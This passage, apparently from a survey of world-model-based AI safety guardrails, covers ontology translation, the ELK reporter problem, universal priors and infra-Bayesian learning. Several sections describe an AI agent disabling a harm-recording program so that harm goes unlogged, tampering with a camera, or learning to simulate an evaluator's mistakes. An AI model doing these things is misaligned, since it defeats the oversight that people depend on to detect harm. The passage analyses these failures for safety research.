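Designers could try to translate the rule into M2's terms instead of leaving M2 out. De Blanc's method for translating goals is to find two tables, one for each direction, that turn a state of one model into a probability distribution over the states of the other. With a good pair of tables, an agent using either model can translate its present state into the other, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what it would have predicted directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match after translation.

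He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search, run ten times from random starting values, found several different solutions. In the best one, each end of the old corridor matched the same end of the new one, so the goal carried over intact. The middle position of the five was split about evenly between the two inner positions of the four.

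A prohibition may not carry over as neatly. Suppose the rule forbids the third of the four positions. By de Blanc's table, the fourth of the five positions has a harm probability of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. With a veto threshold of 0.05, the agent must avoid both, so the forbidden area grows from one position to two. That is tolerable in a corridor, but in a larger model with many inexact matches, the forbidden area might cover most of the map.

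De Blanc's method works less well for the shop, because it matches states by what the agent will sense, and M2 predicts nearly the same observations as M1 except for returns. The best translation would probably go through M1 and give M2 a harm probability near 0.02, while going through M3 would give one closer to 0.70. The disagreement between M1 and M3 therefore becomes a choice between translations, and choosing by predictive fit gives the lenient one. A worst-case rule could keep several translations and use the strictest, but de Blanc doesn't consider this.

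His search also returns a table when there is nothing to translate. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by contrast, gives an exact condition for translation, which can fail. In that paper, an ontology gives each situation a list of numerical features, and a translation is a linear function from the features in one ontology to those in the other. No such function exists if two situations have the same features in the first ontology but different ones in the second. In M2, a customer who buys because she believes the lie may have the same features as one who would have bought anyway. Their features differ in M1, so the rule about false beliefs would then have no exact translation into M2.

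A 2016 thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that connecting goals to new ontologies is many problems of varying difficulty. In one large group, the new model is finer or coarser than the old one. The corridor case belongs to this group, but replacing beliefs with stimulus and response does not, and success with either is weak evidence about the other.

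### Harm that occurs and harm that someone records

Two theories can also agree about the world but disagree about what "harm" refers to. Bengio and colleagues discuss this at the end of their analysis of dependent data. In one theory, H = 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, H = 1 when the recording system has registered harm. The two theories otherwise make the same predictions.

Suppose the shop surveys customers after each message, and a program logs a 1 for every customer who came away with a false belief. As long as the program works, the log shows a 1 exactly when a customer was misled. Both theories then give every log entry the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Error-free records therefore don't favor the occurred-harm theory over the other.

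The program that records harm then breaks and logs 0 for everyone, while the assistant is sending a message that misleads 70 per cent of its readers. The occurred-harm theory gives each 0 a probability of 0.3, because 30 per cent of readers are not misled. The recorded-harm theory describes the program, including its fault, and gives each 0 a probability of 1. If the two theories had equal weight before, six such entries reduce the odds on occurred harm to 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, which is below α = 0.001, so that theory drops out. The data do not distinguish the theories until the recording fails, and after that they favor the recorded-harm theory, which is wrong.

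An agent that gains when harm goes unrecorded has a reason to make that happen. Bengio and colleagues describe a harm marker that is accurate except in a few hard-to-reach states, which the agent can try to reach.

They propose acting before the failure. As α approaches 0, the probability that the plausible set contains both theories at every time up to the first recording failure approaches 1. Suppose the agent now proposes to switch off the survey program. Under the recorded-harm theory this is safe, since nothing will be logged. If the occurred-harm theory counts tampering as a harm, the probability of harm under that theory is 1, and the guardrail blocks the action. As long as nobody tampers and nothing breaks, no observation weakens the occurred-harm theory, so it stays in the plausible set and can block the next attempt.

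Someone has to include tampering in the prohibition, because switching off a survey misleads no customer. A theory in which H means only "the customer has a false belief" therefore gives that act a harm probability of 0. Even with tampering included, the argument does not cover a program that breaks by itself or one that an outsider disables. In those cases, six wrong entries are enough. Bengio and colleagues claim only that an AI system "could attempt to avoid" a first instance of tampering.

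One could add a third theory, in which harm occurs and the log is sometimes wrong. It could predict the string of zeros as well as the recorded-harm theory does, so it would remain among the plausible theories. The Scientist AI design from Bengio and colleagues builds a similar idea into its data by treating a written report of harm as evidence and the harm itself as a hidden fact. If a log suddenly stops recording harm, one possible explanation is that the log is broken, so the lack of reports should not automatically count as safety. This helps less when an instrument fills in the log, because the design accepts direct measurements as facts. The entry would have to state that the counter showed 0 and leave open whether anyone was misled. The designers still have to decide what counts as harm.

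### Choosing between two honest-looking reporters

Even a model with no explicit concept of belief may represent beliefs in some form that its designers don't recognise. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, distinguishes two difficulties in getting an agent to make diamonds. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know exactly but be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model.

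Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the search inside the model. In their example, an AI called SmartVault guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The designers therefore use easy cases that people can judge to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

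Two reporters pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts, and the *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. The first corresponds to harm that occurred, the second to harm that was recorded. They give identical answers on error-free labels, and any mistake in the labels gives the simulator an advantage because it copies the mistake.

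Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie by penalising complexity. The translator looks simpler because it needs only a dictionary, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people reason. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator. They leave some variants open, such as penalties on computing time.

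Friedl and colleagues have since proved two related results. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on performance may still produce a simulator. The second result shows only that this can happen, and it doesn't cover training that uses information about the agent's internal workings.

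A worst-case guardrail can keep both reporters and refuse a plan if either one reports a theft, so the simulator can only add refusals. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern training that has to end with one honest agent. But the translator must be among the candidates, and ten training runs that all produced simulators would provide no caution. Mistaken labels also make the translator less probable. If the posterior allows for a 1 per cent error rate in the labels, and the simulator predicts people's mistakes with 99 per cent confidence, each mistake shifts the odds by a factor of 99 in the simulator's favour, and three shift them by a factor of nearly a million.

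### Allowing only what every reading allows

Khani, Rinard and Liang tested a rule of this kind on language in 2016. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, a system learns to turn questions into database queries from a few examples, without being told which word corresponds to which part of the query. If every mapping that fits the examples gives the same query for a new question, the system returns that query. Otherwise it answers "don't know".

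For example, the system may have seen "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It can then answer "area of Ohio", because every mapping that fits the first three must agree on the fourth. It gets the answer by subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa". If the true mapping is in the family of mappings considered, no answer is wrong, and no other method with that property can answer more questions. On GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about geography, the system made no mistakes even though the data violated its assumptions. It recovered 70 per cent of the query parts and 59 per cent of the complete queries.

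There are infinitely many mappings, but Khani and colleagues show that checking two is enough if the second is chosen at random from a small ball around the first that lies within the set. If those two agree on a question, then with probability 1 all the mappings do. This works because the answers are linear in the mapping and the set has no gaps. An ensemble of neural networks has neither property, so agreement between its members does not give the same guarantee.

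Their rule drops a mapping only when the data contradict it, not when another mapping is more probable. Under that rule, M2 could not have eliminated M3, since no finite number of returns contradicts a rate of 3 per cent. But nearly every probabilistic model would then remain forever, and almost no answer would be unanimous. Requiring exact consistency also means that a single wrong example can remove the true mapping. Khani and colleagues deal with this by allowing a fixed number of errors, which keeps more mappings, so the system answers fewer questions.

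Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses numbers to show how far requiring unanimity can shrink a permission. Someone has a category in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" all fit. All three include 7, but only the first two include 9 and only the first includes 21, so a unanimity rule allows 7 and excludes 9 and 21. If "just the four confirmed numbers" is also a plausible reading, the rule allows no new numbers. The equivalent for a prohibition is an agent that may only repeat approved actions. A prior that favors simple categories prevents this.

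A commenter on Arbital doubts that careful boundaries are the difficult part, using burritos as an example. Designers may hope that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as people would, which the commenter calls hopeless. Or they may define a burrito as whatever an identifying procedure they can actually run would accept given enough time. An agent able to learn what is definitely a burrito would then produce those without any special rule, because they earn the reward. The shop's survey program is a procedure of this kind. Defining harm as what the program records makes the rule easy to learn, but it also makes switching off the program count as harmless.

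## Specifying the set of models

Strict twins, old concepts and rival translations protect people only if they are on the list of candidate models. Designers can leave out the true model, which voids the guarantees, or include so many strange models that the worst-case rule blocks nearly every action.

Suppose the online shop adds fifty models to its list. Each makes the same predictions as M1, except that a different kind of message, which the shop has never sent, does harm with probability 0.9. The shop can't get evidence against any of these models until it sends the kind of message in question. If each of the fifty has a posterior of 0.001, a cut-off of α = 0.05 excludes them all. But to be 95 per cent sure of keeping a true model with a prior of 0.01, the shop needs an α below 0.0005. That includes all fifty, so the guardrail blocks fifty kinds of message, most of them probably harmless.

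So the cut-off alone can't prevent both errors. Much depends on what the list contains and how the prior spreads over it.

### Every computable model

The most inclusive list of models contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. Hutter used it for AIXI, a theoretical agent he proposed in 2000. As in the design by Ebtekar and Cohen, a model's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. AIXI averages over all the models and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

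A program's length depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter, which adds to its length. If the interpreter takes 200 bits, switching languages can change a model's prior by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

The choice of language matters little for pure prediction. When a sequence follows a fixed computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Changing the language therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes before the data outweigh the initial bias.

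Data can't correct beliefs about actions that the agent never takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a poor choice of prior can ruin AIXI's behavior even if the prior gives every computable environment some weight.

One of these is the *dogmatic prior*. It can be built around any computable policy, however foolish, using a model that behaves like an ordinary universal mixture of environments while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the model gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The prior gives this model ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, so the agent believes with probability 1/1.1, or about 0.91, that any departure leads to hell. Even if a departure would otherwise earn the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is at most about 0.09, so an agent that expects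 more than 0.1 from the foolish policy will stick to it. Because it never departs, it never sees evidence against hell, and its belief stays at 0.91.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* relies on a specially designed programming language. Suppose the agent lives for three steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Every program in this language starts with a three-bit code, and a 1 in the code flips the action at that step before the rest of the program receives it. All eight codes are equally long and so have equal weight. Whatever the agent does, the rest of the program is therefore equally likely to receive any sequence of actions. The agent concludes that its actions make no difference, and its behavior depends on how it breaks ties. They admit that the language is unnatural, since even its shortest program has more bits than the agent has steps to live. The method also stops working if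 the agent lives longer while the language stays the same.

In a third example, from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a prior stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from taking any action.

We can't use the usual test of an agent's performance to identify the bad languages, because it averages reward over all computable environments and so needs a universal prior too. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score close to the minimum if the test uses a different prior from the agent's, while any computable policy can score close to the maximum under some choice of prior. Extra exploration is a better remedy. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a model drawn at random from its posterior, can alleviate the problem.

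The hell model works like μ_E in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, with "the agent departs from this policy" as the event. Because AIXI averages over models, the hell model controls its behaviour only with most of the weight. Under a worst-case rule, the hell model only has to be in the plausible set, so at β = 0.99 a little over 1 per cent of the weight is enough. A pessimistic agent could therefore get stuck in any habit. As with the shop's first theft and its first award, the outcome depends only on the priors, which here depend on which events have short descriptions in the chosen language. Designers could try to use a language in which theft is easy to describe and harmless novelties are not. Nobody has shown how to do this in general, and Leike and Hutter write that no answer to the choice of language is in sight.

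### Models that end in disaster

The set can include only the models the safety proof needs, rather than everything. Cohen and Hutter note that any class works if it contains, for each of its models, a copy that ends in disaster once E happens. They limit the models' time and memory, which suits designers who know roughly how complex the events they fear are, even if they can't name those events. For instance, if models may use on the order of t³ operations in their first t steps, a check for E may use on the order of t² operations at step t, or about a million at step 1,000.

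A designer could instead start with the shop's three models and add a disaster copy of each for every one of twenty forbidden events. The resulting 63 models are few enough to calculate with, but the guarantee would cover only those twenty events. Using the full class means designers don't have to list the forbidden events, but nobody can calculate its posterior.

Even a class this large may not include the real world, because the real world includes the agent. An agent that weighs every program within some limit needs more computing power than any one of those programs is allowed, so no model in its class can fully simulate it. AIXI has a more extreme version of this problem. Calculating its posterior exactly would require knowing which programs eventually halt, which no program can determine in general, so a world that contains AIXI isn't computable and isn't in AIXI's class.

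Other agents cause a similar problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who repeatedly play a game and each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Alice uses a strategy outside the class, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a natural class that contains strategies that learn to do well against all its members is known as the *grain of truth problem*, which remains open despite some progress.

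### A world model that people write

People could also write the world model themselves, as engineers do when they prove that a bridge design will bear a given load. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which proposed the guardrail with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over several. The model has to cover every future effect of the AI system that matters for the specification. Where feasible, it should *over-approximate* these effects by allowing for more possibilities than the real world contains.

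A written model of the courier's frozen lake could give a range of 0 to 8 per cent for the share of crossings on which the ice gives way, without predicting the thickness of the ice. If that range contains the true figure, a verifier can certify that crossing respects a limit of 10 per cent. The model can also be incomplete, leaving out the traffic on the road around the lake, since the limit concerns only the ice.

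Both simplifications depend on someone's judgment. The range has to contain the true value in a warm spring as well as in January, and heavy lorries on the road must not weaken the ice near the shore. The verifier checks neither assumption. It proves only that the action is safe if the model is right, so a valid proof doesn't show that the action is safe if the model is wrong. For the shop's rule about false beliefs, nobody knows how to specify a range for what customers will think, except one so wide that the guardrail would block everything.

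Bengio and colleagues, whose guardrail follows the same design, say it is an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme. Good predictions aren't enough to show that a model is safe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, stresses that errors can also enter through an agent's observations, memory, planning, execution or later updates, and can lead to unsafe decisions.

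*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyze, instead of relying on people to write them. The agent would refine its predictions through experience while building a simplified symbolic version of them for the verifier. The paper cites earlier work that could measure the error this simplification introduces. Learning the models would remove much of the labor of writing them, but a measured error in predicting observations doesn't bound the error about a harm that nobody observes.

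Dalrymple took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he set up the Safeguarded AI programme. By 2026 ARIA was also funding work on world models that are incomplete by design. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge ARIA's support in their October 2026 paper and refer readers to an introduction to imprecise beliefs that Dalrymple published that July.

### The nearest wrong model

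A fourth answer is to use theories that cover only the question at hand, instead of looking for a complete true model. Such theories are wanted because, when the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the nearest ones, which can be far off about harm. With independent data, the nearest theories are those with the smallest *relative entropy* (KL divergence) from the truth.

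Suppose a weather station by the lake records every morning whether it snowed overnight and whether the ice holds a test weight as heavy as the courier's van. The two have nothing to do with each other, and every morning is independent of the rest. Neither of the station's theories is right:

| | Probability of snow | Probability that the ice fails | Relative entropy from the truth, nats per morning |
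|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Theory A | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| Theory B | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.087 |

Theory A understates the danger of the ice failing by a factor of a hundred, and Theory B gets it exactly right. But B is wrong about snow, and its error there provides evidence against it every day, while the ice fails only about once in a hundred mornings. On average, the log posterior odds shift towards A by 0.051 nats per morning. If the theories start out equally probable, the odds typically favour A by about 160 to 1 after 100 mornings and about 27,000 to 1 after 200.

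By then the plausible set contains only A, at β = 0.95 as well as at α = 0.05. The worst-case probability that the ice fails is 0.0001, but the true probability is 0.01. More data only make this worse. Unlike the false beliefs of the shop's customers, these failures were recorded all along.

If the station had judged the theories on the ice alone, B would have been ahead by about 37 to 1 after 100 mornings. The snow data are easy to discard in this example because someone knows that snow is irrelevant, but in general nobody knows in advance which data to ignore, and theories will differ in what they cover. Ordinary Bayesian updating requires each theory to assign a probability to everything the agent observes, so it can't handle a theory about ice that assigns no probabilities to snow.

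### Hypotheses with gaps in them

*Infra-Bayesianism* can include such theories. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed it since 2020, when Appel published their first long account of it under the name Diffractor. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel argues that an agent can't hope to learn a world more complex than itself, but can hope to learn some of that world's properties. For example, it might learn that every other bit is 0 in a stream that is otherwise too complicated to predict.

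A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis that the ice fails on one morning in a hundred is the set of all distributions in which the ice fails with probability 0.01, whatever they imply about snow. This set contains the true distribution, even though neither A nor B was true. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only one hypothesis on its list that contains the true distribution, which is a much weaker condition than realizability, which requires one exactly correct distribution.

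Within a hypothesis, the agent gives no member of the set more weight than another. It assumes the member that is worst for it, as if an opponent whom Diffractor calls Murphy were choosing, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward under that assumption. If h(x) is the set of distributions over outcomes y that hypothesis h allows for action x, and r is the reward, the best value the agent can guarantee is

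$$V_h = \max_{x} \; \min_{P \in h(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Robust planning applies the same rule to sets of transition probabilities, and the agent usually knows the set. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent has to learn which set is right. It can assign probabilities to the hypotheses without assigning any to what happens under each one. Uncertainty without probabilities is often called *Knightian*.

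*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city's traffic lights. Residents drive to the beach or to the cinema, and each route crosses the same main road at its own set of lights. The total number of trips is steady, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Suppose each set of lights has a 60-second cycle. If the beach route gets 20 seconds of red and the cinema route 40, the average wait is 3.3 seconds for the beach and 13.3 for the cinema, so the worst case is a day when everyone goes to the cinema. With 30 seconds of red for each, the average wait is 7.5 seconds however the trips are split. The city can find the setting with the best guarantee by learning how many people drive in total, without knowing why they prefer the beach on a given day.

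The same idea allows coarser models. According to Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an agent can merge many detailed states of a decision process into a few broad ones, remain agnostic about what happens inside each, and still have a performance guarantee for the detailed process.

The set can still be too wide. For example, the set of all distributions always contains the truth but gives the agent no guarantee. If the designers aren't sure that the ice fails on one morning in a hundred, they can widen the hypothesis to "between 0.5 and 8 per cent", but each widening weakens the agent's guarantee. But people often know one property of a situation well without knowing the rest, and this approach lets them specify only that property.

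### Where the worst-case rule comes from

Sets of probability distributions are much older than their use in AI. The philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set that represents someone's beliefs a *credal set*. Daniel Ellsberg had shown in 1961 why a single distribution might not be enough. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually pay less for a bet on the unknown urn, whether it is on red or black. No single probability can explain this. If each bet pays $100, the values of the bets on red and black must add up to $100 for each urn, so the bets on the unknown urn can't both be worth less.

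A credal set explains the preference for betting on the known urn. Suppose the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on either color from that urn is then worth $30 in its worst case, while a bet on either color from the known urn is worth $50.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this behavior a foundation in decision theory, called *maxmin expected utility*. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing the worst expected utility over a set of distributions. Their theory differs from the standard one mainly in an axiom about hedging, under which someone who finds two gambles equally good never finds a mixture of them worse. In the example, tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the toss is worth $50 although each bet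 alone is worth $30.

The axioms justify the form of the rule, but they don't help specify which set of models a person ought to have.

### An update rule that remembers

An agent that chooses a plan for its worst-case guarantee can drop the plan halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened, because the worst model before an observation may not be the worst one after it. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel designed their update rule to be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that after an observation the agent still prefers what it would have planned for that observation in advance.

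Diffractor's example is a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, and if the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" is clearly best. What to say when the coin shows heads is less obvious:

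| Answer when the coin shows heads | Expected reward in the first environment | Expected reward in the second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first number in each sum comes from the half of cases where the coin shows tails. Before the toss, the plan to say "tails" either way is better. If the coin then shows heads, an agent that discards the tails cases is left with two environments. One gives 1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", and the other gives the reverse. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

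The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the 0.5 and the 0.25 as fixed amounts attached to each environment, so the comparison gives the same result as before the toss. Each member of a hypothesis therefore has a scale factor and an offset as well as a distribution. The offset records the expected reward from branches of history that can no longer happen. If every set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

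Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps no such record. It recalculates its worst case at every step, so it can depart from its earlier plans, as in the example. But the record is not obviously an improvement for a prohibition. With the record, the first environment counts as less worrying after heads partly because it would have given high reward after tails. A customer the shop misleads doesn't benefit from how well it would have treated her in a situation that didn't arise.

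### What the learning results guarantee

The main theorems concern *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns and a benchmark. In infra-Bayesian learning the benchmark is the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis, V for short, earned in every round:

$$R_T = T\,V - \text{expected total reward over } T \text{ rounds}$$

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually reaches at least the guarantee. Other work on hostile environments often uses a stricter benchmark, the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, explain that in some robust decision processes this benchmark makes the unavoidable regret exponential in the length of an episode, so they measure regret against the guarantee instead. The agent can still earn more than the guarantee. When several hypotheses are true at once, such as "the ice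 fails on one morning in a hundred" and "the ice fails on one morning in a hundred, and only after a thaw", its average reward will be at least about as high as the best guarantee among them.

In a 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds in a class of bandit problems where each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Over a million rounds, that is a shortfall of about 1,000 times a constant that depends on the problem. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a general framework that includes learning in episodes with many steps. For a process with a finite list of states, they reduced the growth in regret from the two-thirds power of the number of episodes to the square root. They also characterized which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at this kind of rate, although their upper and lower bounds don't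 match. Their algorithm isn't efficient enough to run on large problems.

Kosoy and Pathak found the first efficient algorithm for a special case in which actions and outcomes both range over finite-dimensional balls. The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible. It repeats the action with the best worst case according to the ellipsoid and tracks the average outcome. When that average lies far enough outside the ellipsoid, given the number of rounds it is based on, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it and chooses again. Each enlargement adds so much volume that only a few are possible. A simpler version, which repeated every action for a fixed number of rounds, had regret growing as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, or about 10,000 in a million rounds. The language model GPT-6 Astra, working from the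 researchers' notes, improved this to the square root of the number of rounds.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all ways to divide probability among several categories. A simplex is the natural way to describe a message that a customer either understands, misreads or ignores. Another change is to let the actions range over a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where that step is easy but learning is still hard.

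For prohibitions, whether the learner errs toward optimism or pessimism matters more than how fast it learns. The ellipsoid starts out small, so the learner overlooks bad outcomes it hasn't seen, overrates its actions, and discovers the mistake by trying them. It would send the van across the ice to find out whether the ice holds. Kosoy and Pathak describe this as *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The agent assumes the worst within a hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead assumes the worst over all the plausible models and leaves experiments to the mentor.

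Regret bounds can hold despite this because no single round matters much. In a bandit problem nothing carries over from one round to the next, and in the other setting the process restarts after every episode, so neither includes mistakes that can't be undone. The reward also has to be a known function of the action and the observed outcome, so a false belief that doesn't affect the observed outcome doesn't affect the reward. An agent that is also cautious about which hypothesis is true would need something like a mentor to provably learn, and the bandit results don't include one. Finding an efficient algorithm with square-root regret for processes with many states was still an open problem in 2025.

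### A first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a small infra-Bayesian agent on bandits with two arms. In one test, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change at every step for reasons the agent didn't know. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm did better a thousand times in a row, since an opponent could be raising that arm's probability to lure the agent before lowering it. The paper notes that an ordinary Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the two ranges would make the same choice.

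Their other test had a real trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a safe world that was all. In a risky world the better-paying arm sometimes cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm paid better but none for whether the world was risky. The other agents were Bayesian and started with a probability for that too:

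| World | Agent | Share of runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off about once in a hundred. A median regret of 9.6 would then correspond to pulling the trapped arm once, and 39.6 to choosing the poorer arm 99 times out of 100. In a mostly safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore gave up more than half of the available reward to avoid a catastrophe that the Bayesian agent suffered in 3 of 200 runs.

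The result shows that the worst-case rule protects an agent whose prior is badly wrong. It doesn't show what happens when the true model is missing from the agent's hypotheses, because every agent's hypotheses included both the safe and the risky world. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well, and a plausible set with a low enough cut-off would also have included the risky world. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only a finite number of outcomes, a small number of hypotheses and problems without states, and they list larger hypothesis classes and multi-step decisions as future work.

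## Paralysis and lost performance

The infra-Bayesian agent that gave up more than half of its reward in a mostly safe world could at least act. A stricter rule can leave an agent with nothing it may do. Under the worst-case rule, the guardrail allows the actions in the set

$$\{\,a : \max_{i \in S} P(H=1 \mid a, i) \le C\,\}$$

where S is the plausible set and C is the veto threshold. The set is empty if, for each action, at least one plausible model puts the probability of harm above C. It can be a different model each time. In the online shop, M3 excludes "Only two left at this price". A model in which customers with several open orders confuse their parcels excludes "Your parcel has arrived". Sending nothing fails as well, because a customer whose parcel is late goes on believing that it will come today. If the rule covers every way of leaving a customer with a false belief, silence can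 break it as easily as a message can.

Raising C a little doesn't help much, because C tolerates a risk only if it is small under every plausible model. If every plausible model gives a message a harm probability of 0.007, the message passes at C = 0.05. If one model with a posterior of 0.01 gives it 0.70 and the others give it 0, the average is again 0.007, but the guardrail blocks the message if that one model is in the plausible set. Only the cut-off can exclude such models, and the guarantees need a cut-off so low that it excludes very few. This is why a guardrail that met the theorem's condition refused all ten arms of the exploding bandit at the start of most episodes.

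### Absolute rules and small risks

Moral philosophers face the same problem with rules that allow no exceptions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) discuss a skier who is about to cause the deaths of several people, perhaps on purpose. Others can stop the skier only by shooting. If it is always wrong to kill someone who doesn't mean any harm, it isn't clear whether they may shoot a skier who probably does.

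Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory in which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of some lesser good, as a prohibition is supposed to. He sees three possible ways to treat an action that has probability p of breaking the rule: forbid it whenever p is above 0, only when p is 1, or whenever p exceeds some threshold t.

A rule against any risk of a violation forbids nearly every action. Someone with an absolute duty to keep promises may have made one and forgotten it, so any action might break it. On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer adds that a person always has some chance of carrying a deadly disease, so nobody could go near anybody. If the rule instead forbade only actions that are certain to violate the duty, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

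The veto threshold C is an answer of the third kind. Huemer objects that two acts can each stay below a threshold while the pair exceeds it. Suppose a court may convict defendants whose probability of innocence is at most 5 per cent, and it convicts two people who each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent. Each conviction was permissible whatever the court did in the other case, but together they exceed the limit. Cases where the acts interfere with each other don't count. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, whether it is right to cut one depends on whether the other is cut.

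An AI agent performs far more than two acts. If each of 100 acts has an independent 1 per cent chance of violating the prohibition, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If each act has an independent 1 per cent risk of causing harm, the risk that at least one of 500 acts does so is more than 99 per cent. The total can be very different if the risks are not independent. If 100 messages are all harmful or all harmless, depending on whether customers read between the lines, the total risk stays at 1 per cent. If exactly one of the 100 is harmful and nobody knows which, the total risk is 100 per cent, although each message still has a risk of 1 per cent. A limit on the risk of each act therefore leaves the total risk of the run largely undetermined.

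Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, discusses another complaint, that any threshold is arbitrary. It seems odd that an action could be acceptable at a 27 per cent risk of breaking a promise and forbidden at 28. In response, he derives a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone has tickets to a game but may, with probability p, have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any loss. The probability of an outcome at least as good as enjoying the game without breaking a promise is p if they paint, since there must have been a promise, and 1 − p if they go to the game, since there must not have been one. Painting therefore dominates exactly when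 p is at least 0.5.

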